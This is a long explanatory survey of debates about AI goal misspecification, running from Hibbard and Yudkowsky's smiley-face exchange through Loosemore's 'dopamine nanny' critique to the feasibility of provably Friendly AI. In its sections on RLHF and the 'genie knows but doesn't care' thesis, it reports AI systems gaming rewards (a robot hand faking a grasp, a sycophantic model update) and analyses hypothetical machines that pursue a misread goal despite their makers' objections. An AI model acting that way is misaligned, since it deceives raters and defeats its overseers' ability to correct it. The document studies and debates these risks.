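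Suppose the trainers show the AI three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later it encounters a fourth smile, a galaxy and a molecular smiley face. One rule accepts the fourth smile but rejects the smiley face, and another accepts both. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, and the picture of the smiley face doesn't show which answer the trainers would want. The right answer can depend on the purpose of the sorting, since someone sorting paintings would count the painted Mona Lisa as smiling.

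This mistake would hardly matter in a program that sorts photographs, but Hibbard's machine acts to produce whatever its rule accepts. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it can make vast numbers of tiny smiley faces. In his first letter to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers' "frantic frowns" would then come too late, because the smiley faces would far outnumber them.

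The number of possible rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same argument applies to every learner, including children, who do learn what a smile is. The argument is much stronger for a machine that searches for high-scoring outcomes. Suppose a rule wrongly accepts one design in a billion. Random testing would probably never reveal this, but a machine looking for the acceptable design that takes the fewest resources might well find it. Real classifiers have weaknesses of this kind. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to see.

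Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile detector wouldn't be enough, because smiles are only a proxy for happiness. A superintelligence with such a detector might tear off somebody's face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. This part of the objection is a little unfair to Hibbard, who also wanted the machine to attend to voices and body language, predict future happiness, and consider health and wealth. But these are proxies too, and a powerful machine might find ways to produce them without making anyone's life better.

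### The tanks in the forest

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers had 200 photographs, 100 of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each group and tested it on the other half, and it classified every test photograph correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test photographs couldn't reveal this because they, too, showed tanks only on cloudy days.

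Yudkowsky said in 2008 that the story might not be true and that he had never found its source, and he called it possibly apocryphal in a footnote to his chapter. Fraser (1998) told the story earlier, also with 200 photographs, and said it didn't matter whether it had happened.

The tank story is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no first-hand report behind any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and even which pictures were sunny. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, adds that nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to correct the story.

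The story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who says in an email quoted in the LessWrong thread *machine learning and unintended consequences* that it comes from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, though he doesn't claim that anyone checked this.

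*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the talk was about work Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report by his team describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, so if the guess is right, the researchers in the most famous story about this mistake had taken care to avoid it.

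The general point about rules and examples holds without the story, but the evidence doesn't support the impression that networks usually fail this badly. Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of images and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent, a serious loss but well short of total failure. In a 2019 comparison, an older kind of classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark on the photographs, while a neural network relied on the horses themselves. However, the same network may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

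### The letters of June 2006

Hibbard read a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter and objected that he had never proposed using a network like the one in the tank story. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) says that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard saw reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and that many algorithms could fit, including ones not yet invented. He counted evolution and the scientific method as examples.

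Yudkowsky replied that the problem affects learning from labelled examples in general, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He complained that Hibbard could always appeal to some better algorithm without saying how it would avoid the problem. This was fair, but so was Hibbard's complaint that Yudkowsky was claiming a whole family of methods must fail based on one primitive network that may never have existed.

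Hibbard's main objection was that the smiley-face story is inconsistent, because it involves a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a human face. He expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than people do.

In his second letter, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell the two apart, but denied that it would therefore classify them as Hibbard wished. He imagined somebody who wants a network that detects cloudy days, trains it on the same photographs and finds that it has learned to detect tanks. That person would think the network stupid only because he wanted it to detect clouds.

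Yudkowsky was right about this, and Hibbard's 2001 design shows why. In that design, simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers build the result into much more intelligent machines. An intelligent machine could know everything about drawings and faces while its rewards still came from the cruder rule the simple machines had learned. Hibbard could avoid this by waiting until recognition was very good, but the recognition would have to withstand a superintelligence searching for its mistakes.

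Hibbard accepted part of the correction. He agreed that Yudkowsky's suggested wording, "classify in the same way humans do", was better than "recognize as accurately as any human". He also said that he no longer supported hard-wired recognition and would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He wanted Yudkowsky to criticise his 2004 design instead.

That design has two layers, both of which keep learning. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises as human agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as recognised by the first layer. Hibbard argued that people understand one another because they mostly agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. Everyone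 agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being, so the machine would agree too.

This is a much better answer than his remark about stupidity, because it changes what the machine is rewarded for. If people can reject the smiley face when the machine first considers making one, the original training examples don't have to cover it. But Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He replied that the machine might build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", and in 2008 he imagined it making huge numbers of things resembling programmers who say that hydrogen atoms are happy.

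The design is circular because the machine learns who is human from the agreement of those it already classifies as human. If it ever classifies a speaker as human, the speaker's approval begins to count, and the machine can manufacture more speakers than there are people. Hibbard's appeal to consensus assumes that the machine is consulting the right group. Yudkowsky didn't show that the machine would make this mistake, but the design as Hibbard described it has no independent way to correct it.

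Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement learning could not produce real intelligence. Hibbard answered that in that case it could not be dangerous, and asked him to argue that it could not produce intelligence instead. Yudkowsky declined because explaining his model of intelligence would take too long. He promised Hibbard a footnote about the newer design but kept the 2001 quotation, since the later papers had no paragraph that introduced the idea as clearly.

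*Magical Categories* also considers cases that people themselves haven't decided how to classify. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case divided the country. Nobody in ancient Greece had faced such a choice, so the considerations that bear on it did not influence the labels. Hibbard had claimed agreement only where a human consensus exists, so he could accept the example, but a superintelligence would create many new situations of this kind.

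Yudkowsky called the underlying mistake the fallacy of magical categories. Someone commits it by picking a simple word such as "happy" or "good" and expecting a learning program to absorb everything people mean by it. He concluded that Friendly AI is a problem of communication rather than coercion and that its designers would have to go beyond learning from labelled examples. He did not say in the post what they should do instead.

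### Learning which values are right

In his first letter, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have liked to use a more precise example, AIXI, but that it would have taken too much space to explain. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, and Daniel Dewey examined it in *Learning What to Value* (2011). An agent like AIXI chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. Its designers can try to make reward come only from doing what they want, but the agent chooses actions only for the reward and will get it another way if it finds one.

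Dewey proposed an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and learns about it from evidence. He called this a value learner. Leaving out some details, it gives an action *a* the value

*V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]*

The outer sum covers every future *h* that might follow from the action, weighted by its probability. The inner sum covers every candidate utility function *U*, weighted by how likely it is to be the right one given what happens in that future. So the agent can give weight to both rules about smiles, whereas Hibbard's machine would have settled on one.

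Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the rule that only people's smiles count and 0.1 to the rule that any smiling shape counts, with scores running from 0 to 1. A galaxy filled with drawings of smiles scores 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so its expected value is 0.1. A world of happy people scores 1 under the first rule and almost 0 under the second, so its expected value is about 0.9, and the agent chooses the people. But if the second rule adds a point for every smile without limit, the drawings could score so highly that the agent would choose them even though that rule has a probability of only 0.1. The designers must therefore also decide how to compare scores from different rules.

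Designers must also specify what counts as evidence. If a spoken "yes" always raises the probability that happiness has been achieved, the chirping speakers become a threat again. The agent needs to treat the word as evidence only when it comes from a person who means it, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from external reference semantics in 2001.

Hibbard addressed a related problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), proposing that an agent should build a model of the world from its observations and then calculate utility from that model. An agent rewarded for what its camera shows might hang a picture of smiling people in front of the lens. An agent using Hibbard's method would gain nothing, because its model would include the picture and show that nobody was happier. He acknowledged that the designers would have to describe in advance what the agent should look for in its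 model, which requires assumptions about the world.

This approach deals well with agents that deceive their own sensors, but not with the molecular smiley faces, which would really exist and so would also appear in the model. The designers would still need a description that picks out only people and their happiness.

### Training on human ratings

Companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As in Hibbard's plan, a program that has learned to predict human reactions guides the training of a more capable system. Companies can also collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, which brings the method closer to his 2004 design.

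The method can teach goals that nobody knows how to write down. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. But when their team used the same approach to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. The raters had rewarded the appearance of success, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

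Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this gets worse with heavier optimisation. They used one large reward model in place of true human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against an imitation, its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while its score from the imitation kept rising. Developers often limit the damage by penalising the language model for departing too far from its original behaviour. Hibbard's plan contains no such limit, and Yudkowsky's objection is about a machine without one.

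OpenAI came closer to rewarding happiness itself in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that the new signal had probably weakened the one that had limited flattery. The ratings accurately recorded what pleased users at the time, because people like praise. Hibbard had foreseen this danger and wanted machines to give much more weight to long-term happiness, but a thumbs-up given seconds after an answer is little evidence of long-term happiness.

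Developers have also returned to written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model does much of the rating, guided by a short list of principles. These principles are somewhat like the laws Hibbard wanted to replace with learned values, but here they help decide which values the system learns.

A larger difference is that Hibbard's machine would keep its happiness detector and act to satisfy it, whereas a language model is normally used without its reward model once training ends. The ratings have changed how the language model behaves, but they have not given it a built-in goal of earning high ratings, and its developers can't directly inspect what goals, if any, it has learned instead.

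## The case that an intelligent machine would not misread its instructions

Richard Loosemore of Wells College shared Hibbard's suspicion of the smiley-face story and generalized it. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argued that a machine that misread its instructions so badly would be too incoherent to threaten anyone. If he was right, the gap between stated and intended goals should narrow as machines become more intelligent.

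The nanny comes from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by the psychologist Gary Marcus. He suggested that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore found much the same idea in an FAQ Muehlhauser had written for MIRI, in which a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore pointed out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he saw no reason to call the proposal superintelligent when it came from a machine.

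### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore asked readers to imagine the programmers arguing with the nanny. They remind it that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error could make it act against their intentions, and that the drip is a perfect example of this. The story can continue only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care.

Loosemore called the assumption behind this reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine can be unsure about many things, such as whether it will rain, but once it has reached a conclusion, no evidence will make it doubt its reasoning. Loosemore thought he saw the doctrine in a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" with enormous power and a completely literal understanding of rules.

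An intelligent machine would have plenty of reasons to doubt itself. It would know that many abstract concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that changes to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects. It would also know that it has to cut long searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. Loosemore didn't believe that a coherent mind could know all this and still act as if it were infallible.

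*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version that Loosemore posted on LessWrong in 2015, argues that a machine that ignored one inconvenient truth would probably have ignored others throughout its "childhood", and so could hardly have become superintelligent. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a machine that means to reply to a move in a postal chess game but takes the baby out to the compost heap instead, and said that nobody would expect such a machine to conquer the world.

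His argument can be set out like this:

1. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to reason well about nearly everything, including how people would try to stop it.
2. A machine that reasons this well knows that it makes mistakes, and treats strong contrary evidence as a sign of one.
3. When people everywhere protest against the drip, the machine has overwhelming evidence that the drip is not what "make people happy" means.
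4. If it goes ahead anyway, it is ignoring evidence that it has made a mistake.
5. A machine that ignores such evidence here would ignore it elsewhere too, and would never have become so capable.
6. Therefore no machine could both overpower humanity and force the drip on people because it had misread its instructions.

Loosemore accused the nanny of inconsistency, which is a fault by anyone's standards, so his argument doesn't depend on the machine sharing human morality. He was answering people who said that disaster would follow even if programmers did their best to make the machine friendly, so he thought it unfair to reply that programmers might leave out an obvious safeguard. In a version of the argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that the disaster stories "practically demolish themselves".

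### A mind made of weak constraints

Loosemore blamed these stories on a picture of AI he called Canonical Logical AI. In this picture, a machine thinks by combining symbols with clear meanings according to logical rules. It also has a utility function to maximise and an explicit list of goals, and a mistake in one of those goals can be disastrous.

He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which a very large number of simple elements each influence many others and keep adjusting until they satisfy as many of the constraints between them as possible. The constraints are weak in that any one of them can give way to the rest.

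One of Loosemore's examples was an early model of word recognition called Interactive Activation. Suppose a blot covers part of the last letter in a four-letter word that begins W-O-R, so that the letter could be either R or K. Only WORK is an English word, so the elements that stand for WORK become more active and strengthen K, which strengthens WORK further. The system settles on K without any rule about blots.

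Such a machine would work out what "happy" means in the same way. Happy people usually feel pleasure, but they also tend to have friends, make choices and not be terrified of being injected. The drip satisfies the first constraint and breaks most of the others, so the machine would reject it as a way of making people happy. Loosemore wanted the machine's motives, as well as its understanding, to work like this so that no single definition could make the whole system fail.

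As evidence, Loosemore observed that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion of the other kind, human beings, already existed. A commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* replied that some of those people would kill someone for getting in their way. Loosemore conceded that nobody had built a complete artificial system of the other kind either, and that nobody could prove mathematically that one would behave correctly.

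He relied instead on the constraints being largely independent, so that thousands would have to fail at once before the machine made a terrible mistake. Another commenter doubted that they were independent, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a majority vote of nine constraints decides whether a plan would make people happy, and each constraint is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09 per cent of the time. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw, such as a biased set of training examples, makes all nine wrong together, the majority is wrong about 1.1 per cent of the time. Adding more constraints with the same flaw cannot reduce this below 1 per cent.

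The constraints could also work perfectly and still produce a result most people would hate. One critic in the discussion pointed out that some intelligent people think humanity should die out, and asked what would stop a machine from weighing everything and agreeing with them. Loosemore answered that a vast number of ethical constraints would have to disappear for no reason. The critic replied that weak constraints could remain and still be outweighed. Loosemore's design makes a bizarre reading of an order less likely, but it doesn't determine how much weight each constraint should have.

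### Building "Do What I Mean"

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of objection before Loosemore made it. In his 2008 chapter he pointed out that the code is the AI, and that programmers don't hand it to a separate AI that looks it over and returns it if it does the wrong thing. In a 2011 conference paper he complained that even competent programmers imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code, sees what they were trying to do and corrects their mistakes. But a machine will correct such mistakes only if its code and training give it a motive to do so.

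The programmers could try to supply that something by telling the machine to do what they mean. "Do What I Mean" was the name of a feature in an old programming system that guessed what a user intended to type. Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea for an AI to check its code against its programmers' intentions, but he warned that the programmers could get the checking code wrong too. If they told the machine to maximise their satisfaction, it might rewire their brains, as in the second of his 2001 dialogues.

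Loosemore thought this made no sense, because a machine that has to consult the programmers before it acts would have to ask them before rewiring their brains. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly adding a rule that efficiency comes before everything else, and thought designers could avoid the problem by making efficiency a low priority.

Yudkowsky's machine treats approval as a quantity to increase, and rewiring people is one way to increase it. Loosemore's machine must get approval before doing anything, so it can't rewire people to get their permission for the rewiring. Loosemore's check is better, but somebody still has to define what counts as asking and as approval. A machine that may act only after a "yes" could choose whichever explanation of its plan was most likely to get one.

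In the 2015 discussion, Loosemore described his check in more detail. The machine would first consider whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan involved force, the machine would ask a sample of people, and at any sign of objections it would ask everyone on Earth. A single objection would stop it from forcing anyone to go along. One commenter thought this would work even worse than a homeowners' association, because anybody could block everything out of spite. Another worried about manipulation. Loosemore replied that a weak-constraint machine would recognise manipulation as a form of deception and connect it with harm. The machine probably would recognise manipulation, but whether it would therefore refrain depends on how its goals relate to its understanding.

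### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) begins with somebody who asks a superintelligent genie to fulfill their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. Bensinger's explanation was that the genie understands the wish, perhaps better than the person who made it, but fulfilling it isn't one of the genie's goals. A superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody built this one to be cruel.

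Bensinger thought people confused the finished superintelligence with the "seed", the much simpler program from which it grows. The finished machine could easily work out what its makers should have written, but they need that answer when they write the seed, before the superintelligence exists. They can't tell the seed to follow the true meaning of their words, because it may not yet understand that instruction. Bensinger also suspected that working out what people mean might be as hard as working out what they value, since their words often make sense only if you know what they care about.

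Loosemore wanted to raise the machine from a "baby state" and watch its motives at every stage, so that its understanding and its goals would develop together. This would help with the timing problem, provided the people watching could tell a young machine that cares what they mean from one whose goals have only happened to agree with theirs so far. Bensinger's argument also applies less directly to language models, which learn a lot about what words mean before their developers train them to follow instructions.

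In 2015, a commenter called Furcas used Bensinger's point against Loosemore. Furcas agreed that the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility was crazy but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. Furcas argued that the nanny would listen to the protests, change its beliefs, and understand that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what its programmers wanted.

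Loosemore called this nonsensical. He said he had invented the doctrine to name exactly this behaviour, in which a machine keeps to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that the reading is wrong. He added that Omohundro had readily agreed at the 2014 symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were discussing.

Another commenter suggested "value infallibility" as a better name. The nanny could be uncertain about every fact, including facts about its own reasoning, even if nothing in its design represented the possibility that its goal was mistaken. This distinguishes certainty about facts from certainty about goals, which Loosemore's term combines, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to find such a machine strange.

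The opposing argument can also be written as a list:

1. A machine chooses actions by whatever criterion its design uses to rank outcomes.
2. That criterion may differ from what its makers intended.
3. When the machine discovers the difference, its beliefs change, but its criterion changes only if the design makes the criterion depend on those beliefs.
4. A machine can be very good at predicting and planning without such a dependence.
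5. Therefore a machine could know exactly what its makers intended, do something else, and still be capable enough to overpower them.

### Where the two arguments part

Both sides accept that a superintelligence would know people hate the drip, but they disagree about what this shows. Loosemore's third premise is that the protests show the machine has misunderstood its goal. This assumes that its goal is whatever people mean by "happy".

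One commenter gave the criterion in the code a neutral name, B001. The programmers hoped that B001 would match benevolence, but it doesn't, and another criterion, B002, would have matched better. The machine can discover all this and still conclude, correctly, that the dopamine drip scores highest on B001. From people's protests it learns a good deal about B002 and perhaps nothing new about B001. It hasn't misread an instruction, because B001 isn't a sentence that it interprets, so Loosemore's charge of inconsistency fails against this machine.

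Loosemore's charge succeeds against a machine whose goal is a concept that it keeps correcting as it learns. If the machine aims to make people happy in the ordinary sense, anything it learns about that sense also clarifies its goal. A very capable machine of this kind that insisted on the dopamine drip would be making an extraordinary mistake, and he could fairly ask why it didn't make equally bad ones elsewhere.

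Several designs discussed earlier can be sorted by what a protest would change:

| Design | Form of the goal | What a protest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | A fixed rule for what counts as winning | Nothing |
| Hibbard's 2001 machine | A fixed happiness detector | The machine's score, but not the detector |
| Yudkowsky's 2001 design and assistance games | An uncertain estimate of what people want | The estimate |
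| Loosemore's swarm relaxation | Many weak constraints that also shape understanding | The balance among the constraints |

Ordinary software often has a fixed criterion. A commenter with experience of numerical optimisation recalled that George Dantzig, a pioneer of the field, used a computer to design himself a weight-loss diet, and it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. The answer solved the problem exactly as he had written it, and his wife Anne could laugh it off. The commenter worried about machines that act on their answers before anyone can catch the mistake. Loosemore could reply that a program with so little understanding of food could never outwit anybody. The example shows that powerful optimisation can exist without understanding, but the disagreement is about a machine that has both.

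Another commenter compared the goal to faulty arithmetic. If programmers hard-wired a buggy calculator into an AI, it would get sums wrong and never notice, because it would check them with the same calculator. This comparison helps Loosemore more than the commenter intended, because an AI with bad arithmetic would also miscalculate its budgets and its rockets, so it would keep failing, as his fifth premise predicts. A wrong goal needn't cause such failures. As someone else in the discussion explained, a system highly optimised for the wrong supergoal won't keep making mistakes as it pursues that goal, because everything else about it works.

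Human behaviour is some evidence that an intelligent creature can learn what its motives were selected for without making that its goal. Evolution favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and many people who understand this use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake. Evolution had no intentions, so the comparison with programmers is loose.

One of Loosemore's defenders argued that engineers would have to deliberately separate a machine's goals from its knowledge, and compared this to designing a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button. This argument may be true of a machine that gets its instructions in words and already understands them, but it is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where designers often use a fixed score because it is easy to compute.

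Even if a machine keeps using its understanding to correct its goal, part of that goal must stay fixed. If new evidence leads the machine to revise its goal, something must make that evidence count as a reason to do so. One commenter argued that this would have to be a higher goal, and that he saw no useful way to do without a fixed goal at the top. Loosemore might answer that a swarm has no single top goal, but its designers would still have to give it a tendency to let people's protests affect what it does as well as what it believes.

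Loosemore's argument therefore works better against the claim that disaster is inevitable than as proof that it is impossible. He also predicted that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm. A machine that maximises B001 might well adopt a better way of reasoning, but it would judge the change by B001 and have no reason to give B001 up. Loosemore assumed that the checking code would survive the redesign and have final authority, which is the point in dispute.

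### Superintelligence without common sense

Later critics raised the objection again without relying on Loosemore's design. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret what a speaker means in context, so engineers would be unlikely to forget to add it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related argument in the *New York Times* in 2019. She was responding to Stuart Russell, who had imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell doubted that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence and still lack their common sense. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense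 of self can't easily be separated from the rest. If she is right, a machine with superhuman planning but no common sense may be impossible to build.

Russell had already discussed a similar argument, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Human Compatible*. He replied that a machine with a fixed objective may understand the problems it causes for people without regarding them as problems. Bensinger gives the same answer, which shows that "common sense" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean knowing that people don't want to die, which a capable climate system would surely know, or it can mean treating this as a reason not to kill them. A machine doesn't acquire that reason just by learning the fact.

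Mitchell's point about integration is harder to answer than Pinker's because it challenges the assumption that knowledge and motive can be separate in a general intelligence. Some psychopaths understand other people's wishes well enough to exploit them but are not moved by them, which suggests that knowledge and motive can be at least partly separate even in humans. But psychopaths still have human desires and grow up among other people, so they are weak evidence about a machine with a single fixed aim. A chess program has such an aim and plays better than any human, but it does not need to understand people to win.

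## The case that Friendly AI was the wrong way to frame the problem

Loosemore and Mitchell doubted that a highly intelligent machine would pursue a goal its makers never intended. Other critics thought it might, or left the question open, but objected to the Singularity Institute's plan for addressing the problem. By 2010 the Institute's researchers wanted to work out a theory of Friendliness before building an AI, preferably to a design proved safe. A reader can agree that stated and intended goals differ and still reject this plan.

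### Sound advice and no design

In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) said he was sceptical about a sudden leap to superhuman machines, and complained that people who expect one take it for granted that intelligence is a kind of computation. A year later, in his commentary on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he found nothing wrong with Yudkowsky's warning to designers about philosophical and technical failures. But he compared it to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is sound advice that doesn't tell an investor which shares to buy.

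Allen also thought that Yudkowsky had left out how engineers work. Engineers modify and test designs they inherit, so the first practical question is which existing system to start from. Yudkowsky had asked his readers to "flash forward" to a time when the AI is already superhuman. Allen replied that the risks depend on what happens in between. A machine that reasons from explicit principles will fail in different ways from one whose behaviour emerges from many small learned adjustments, and a superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars may be dangerous in different ways from one developed from battlefield robots.

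Yudkowsky's advice was more useful than the stockbroker's because it ruled out designs people were proposing, such as Hibbard's fixed happiness detector. But Allen was right that it matters how the AI is built. If an AI's supergoal is written in its code, a programmer can check it for mistakes. A language model has no goal written in its code, so its developers have to infer from tests what it is pursuing. In the same volume, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended theories on which value depends on what people would prefer under ideal conditions, which addresses what an AI should aim for but not Allen's question of what to build.

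### Can anyone prove that a machine is Friendly?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in a 2006 blog post that nobody could prove an AI Friendly. Arguments of this kind rely on known limits of mathematics. A simple version, which is not Legg's own, runs like this:

1. Suppose a checking program could examine any AI and always say correctly whether it will ever harm anyone.
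2. Take any computer program *P*, and build a machine that runs *P* and does one harmful thing if *P* ever stops.
3. That machine is harmless exactly when *P* runs for ever.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.
5. So no such checker exists.

This rules out a checker that works on every AI, but a designer needs a proof for only one. The engineers in Yudkowsky's chip example choose a circuit they can verify instead of trying to verify every possible one.

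Legg's technical work suggests that designers who insist on a mind simple enough to analyse may have to settle for a weak one. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that a program able to learn to predict a very wide range of sequences must itself be highly complex. It also shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that a program has this ability.

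But Legg's theorem is about proving how well a program predicts. Designers might leave that to testing and prove only that the machine will keep the same goal each time it rewrites itself. The Institute's own researchers tried this and ran into another limit, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in 2013. A consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that accepts a successor only after proving that the successor's actions will be safe therefore has trouble approving one that reasons just as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial ways around the obstacle, but none was a design for an AI.

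Other critics thought that even a completed proof would guarantee little. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, pointed out in a 2010 post that IEET republished that a proof about a real computer has to assume a theory of physics, which may later be revised. More seriously, somebody has to translate "safety" into a precise goal *G* before anyone can prove that a machine will achieve it. If the translation is bad, the machine will provably pursue the wrong goal. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a forum post, adds that the proof might simply contain a mistake. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) held that hard guarantees are impossible for any adaptive, fallible system in an unpredictable environment. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* argues that, in practice, research proceeds by trial and error, so somebody may stumble on superintelligence while adjusting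 a promising program that nobody designed for proof.

The case for seeking proofs doesn't depend on perfect safety, however. Suppose each rewrite has an independent probability *ε* of corrupting the machine's goals. The probability that the goals survive *n* rewrites is

*(1 − ε)^n*

If *ε* is one in a thousand, the goals have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand, and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. Ordinary testing can't easily show that *ε* is small enough. A proof covers all the rewrites at once, even if some doubt remains about its assumptions. The odds are much better if the machine notices and repairs corrupted goals, as Yudkowsky's 2001 design was supposed to do, or if it rarely rewrites itself.

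All these objections are to Friendly AI as a remedy. If nobody can prove a machine safe, the gap between stated and intended goals is harder to close, so building the machine looks more dangerous. Legg himself has long regarded advanced AI as a serious risk.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* and shared its aim, but in an essay on the morality of AI he predicted that the central goal it proposed for an AI would not last (Goertzel, 2002). He believed that stable minds put abstract values at the top and derive concrete ones from them. "Be good to humans" is concrete, and he thought it would seem unnatural to a mind very unlike ours. A machine that began with this value at the top would probably reorder its values as it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky expected the machine to judge each rewrite by its present goals and so keep them. Goertzel thought that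 intelligence is too fluid for a fixed goal to keep controlling the rewrites, but he admitted that no existing theory could settle the matter.

Goertzel's own system, Novamente, tried to increase the satisfaction of a component called a PleasureNode. That satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, held a diverse set of them or preserved old ones that had proved useful. Goertzel called such values easy because programmers can define them mathematically. Life and the happiness of others were hard values, which the system would have to learn from teachers. The teachers could increase its pleasure when it was among living and happy beings. He expected the easy values to survive self-modification better than the hard ones, which he gave "at least a prayer of survival".

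Even if Goertzel was right about which values last, people need the machine to keep the values that protect them. A machine that values new and varied patterns could keep that value through any number of rewrites and place no value on human beings. He partly recognized this when he warned that a system might reach superhuman intelligence without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy.

His better-known attack is *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). The scary idea was that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a proof of safety, or something close to one, will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself:

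1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them may not be good enough.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level will quite probably go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so fast that people can't stop it.
4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

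He found the first premise reasonably plausible but beside the point because, as *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes him, nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to build one with a roughly human-like architecture and goals that looked Friendly, then raise it "in a caring way" and integrate it into society. He rejected the second premise because human values have changed a great deal over time and still work. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was and doubted that anyone else did.

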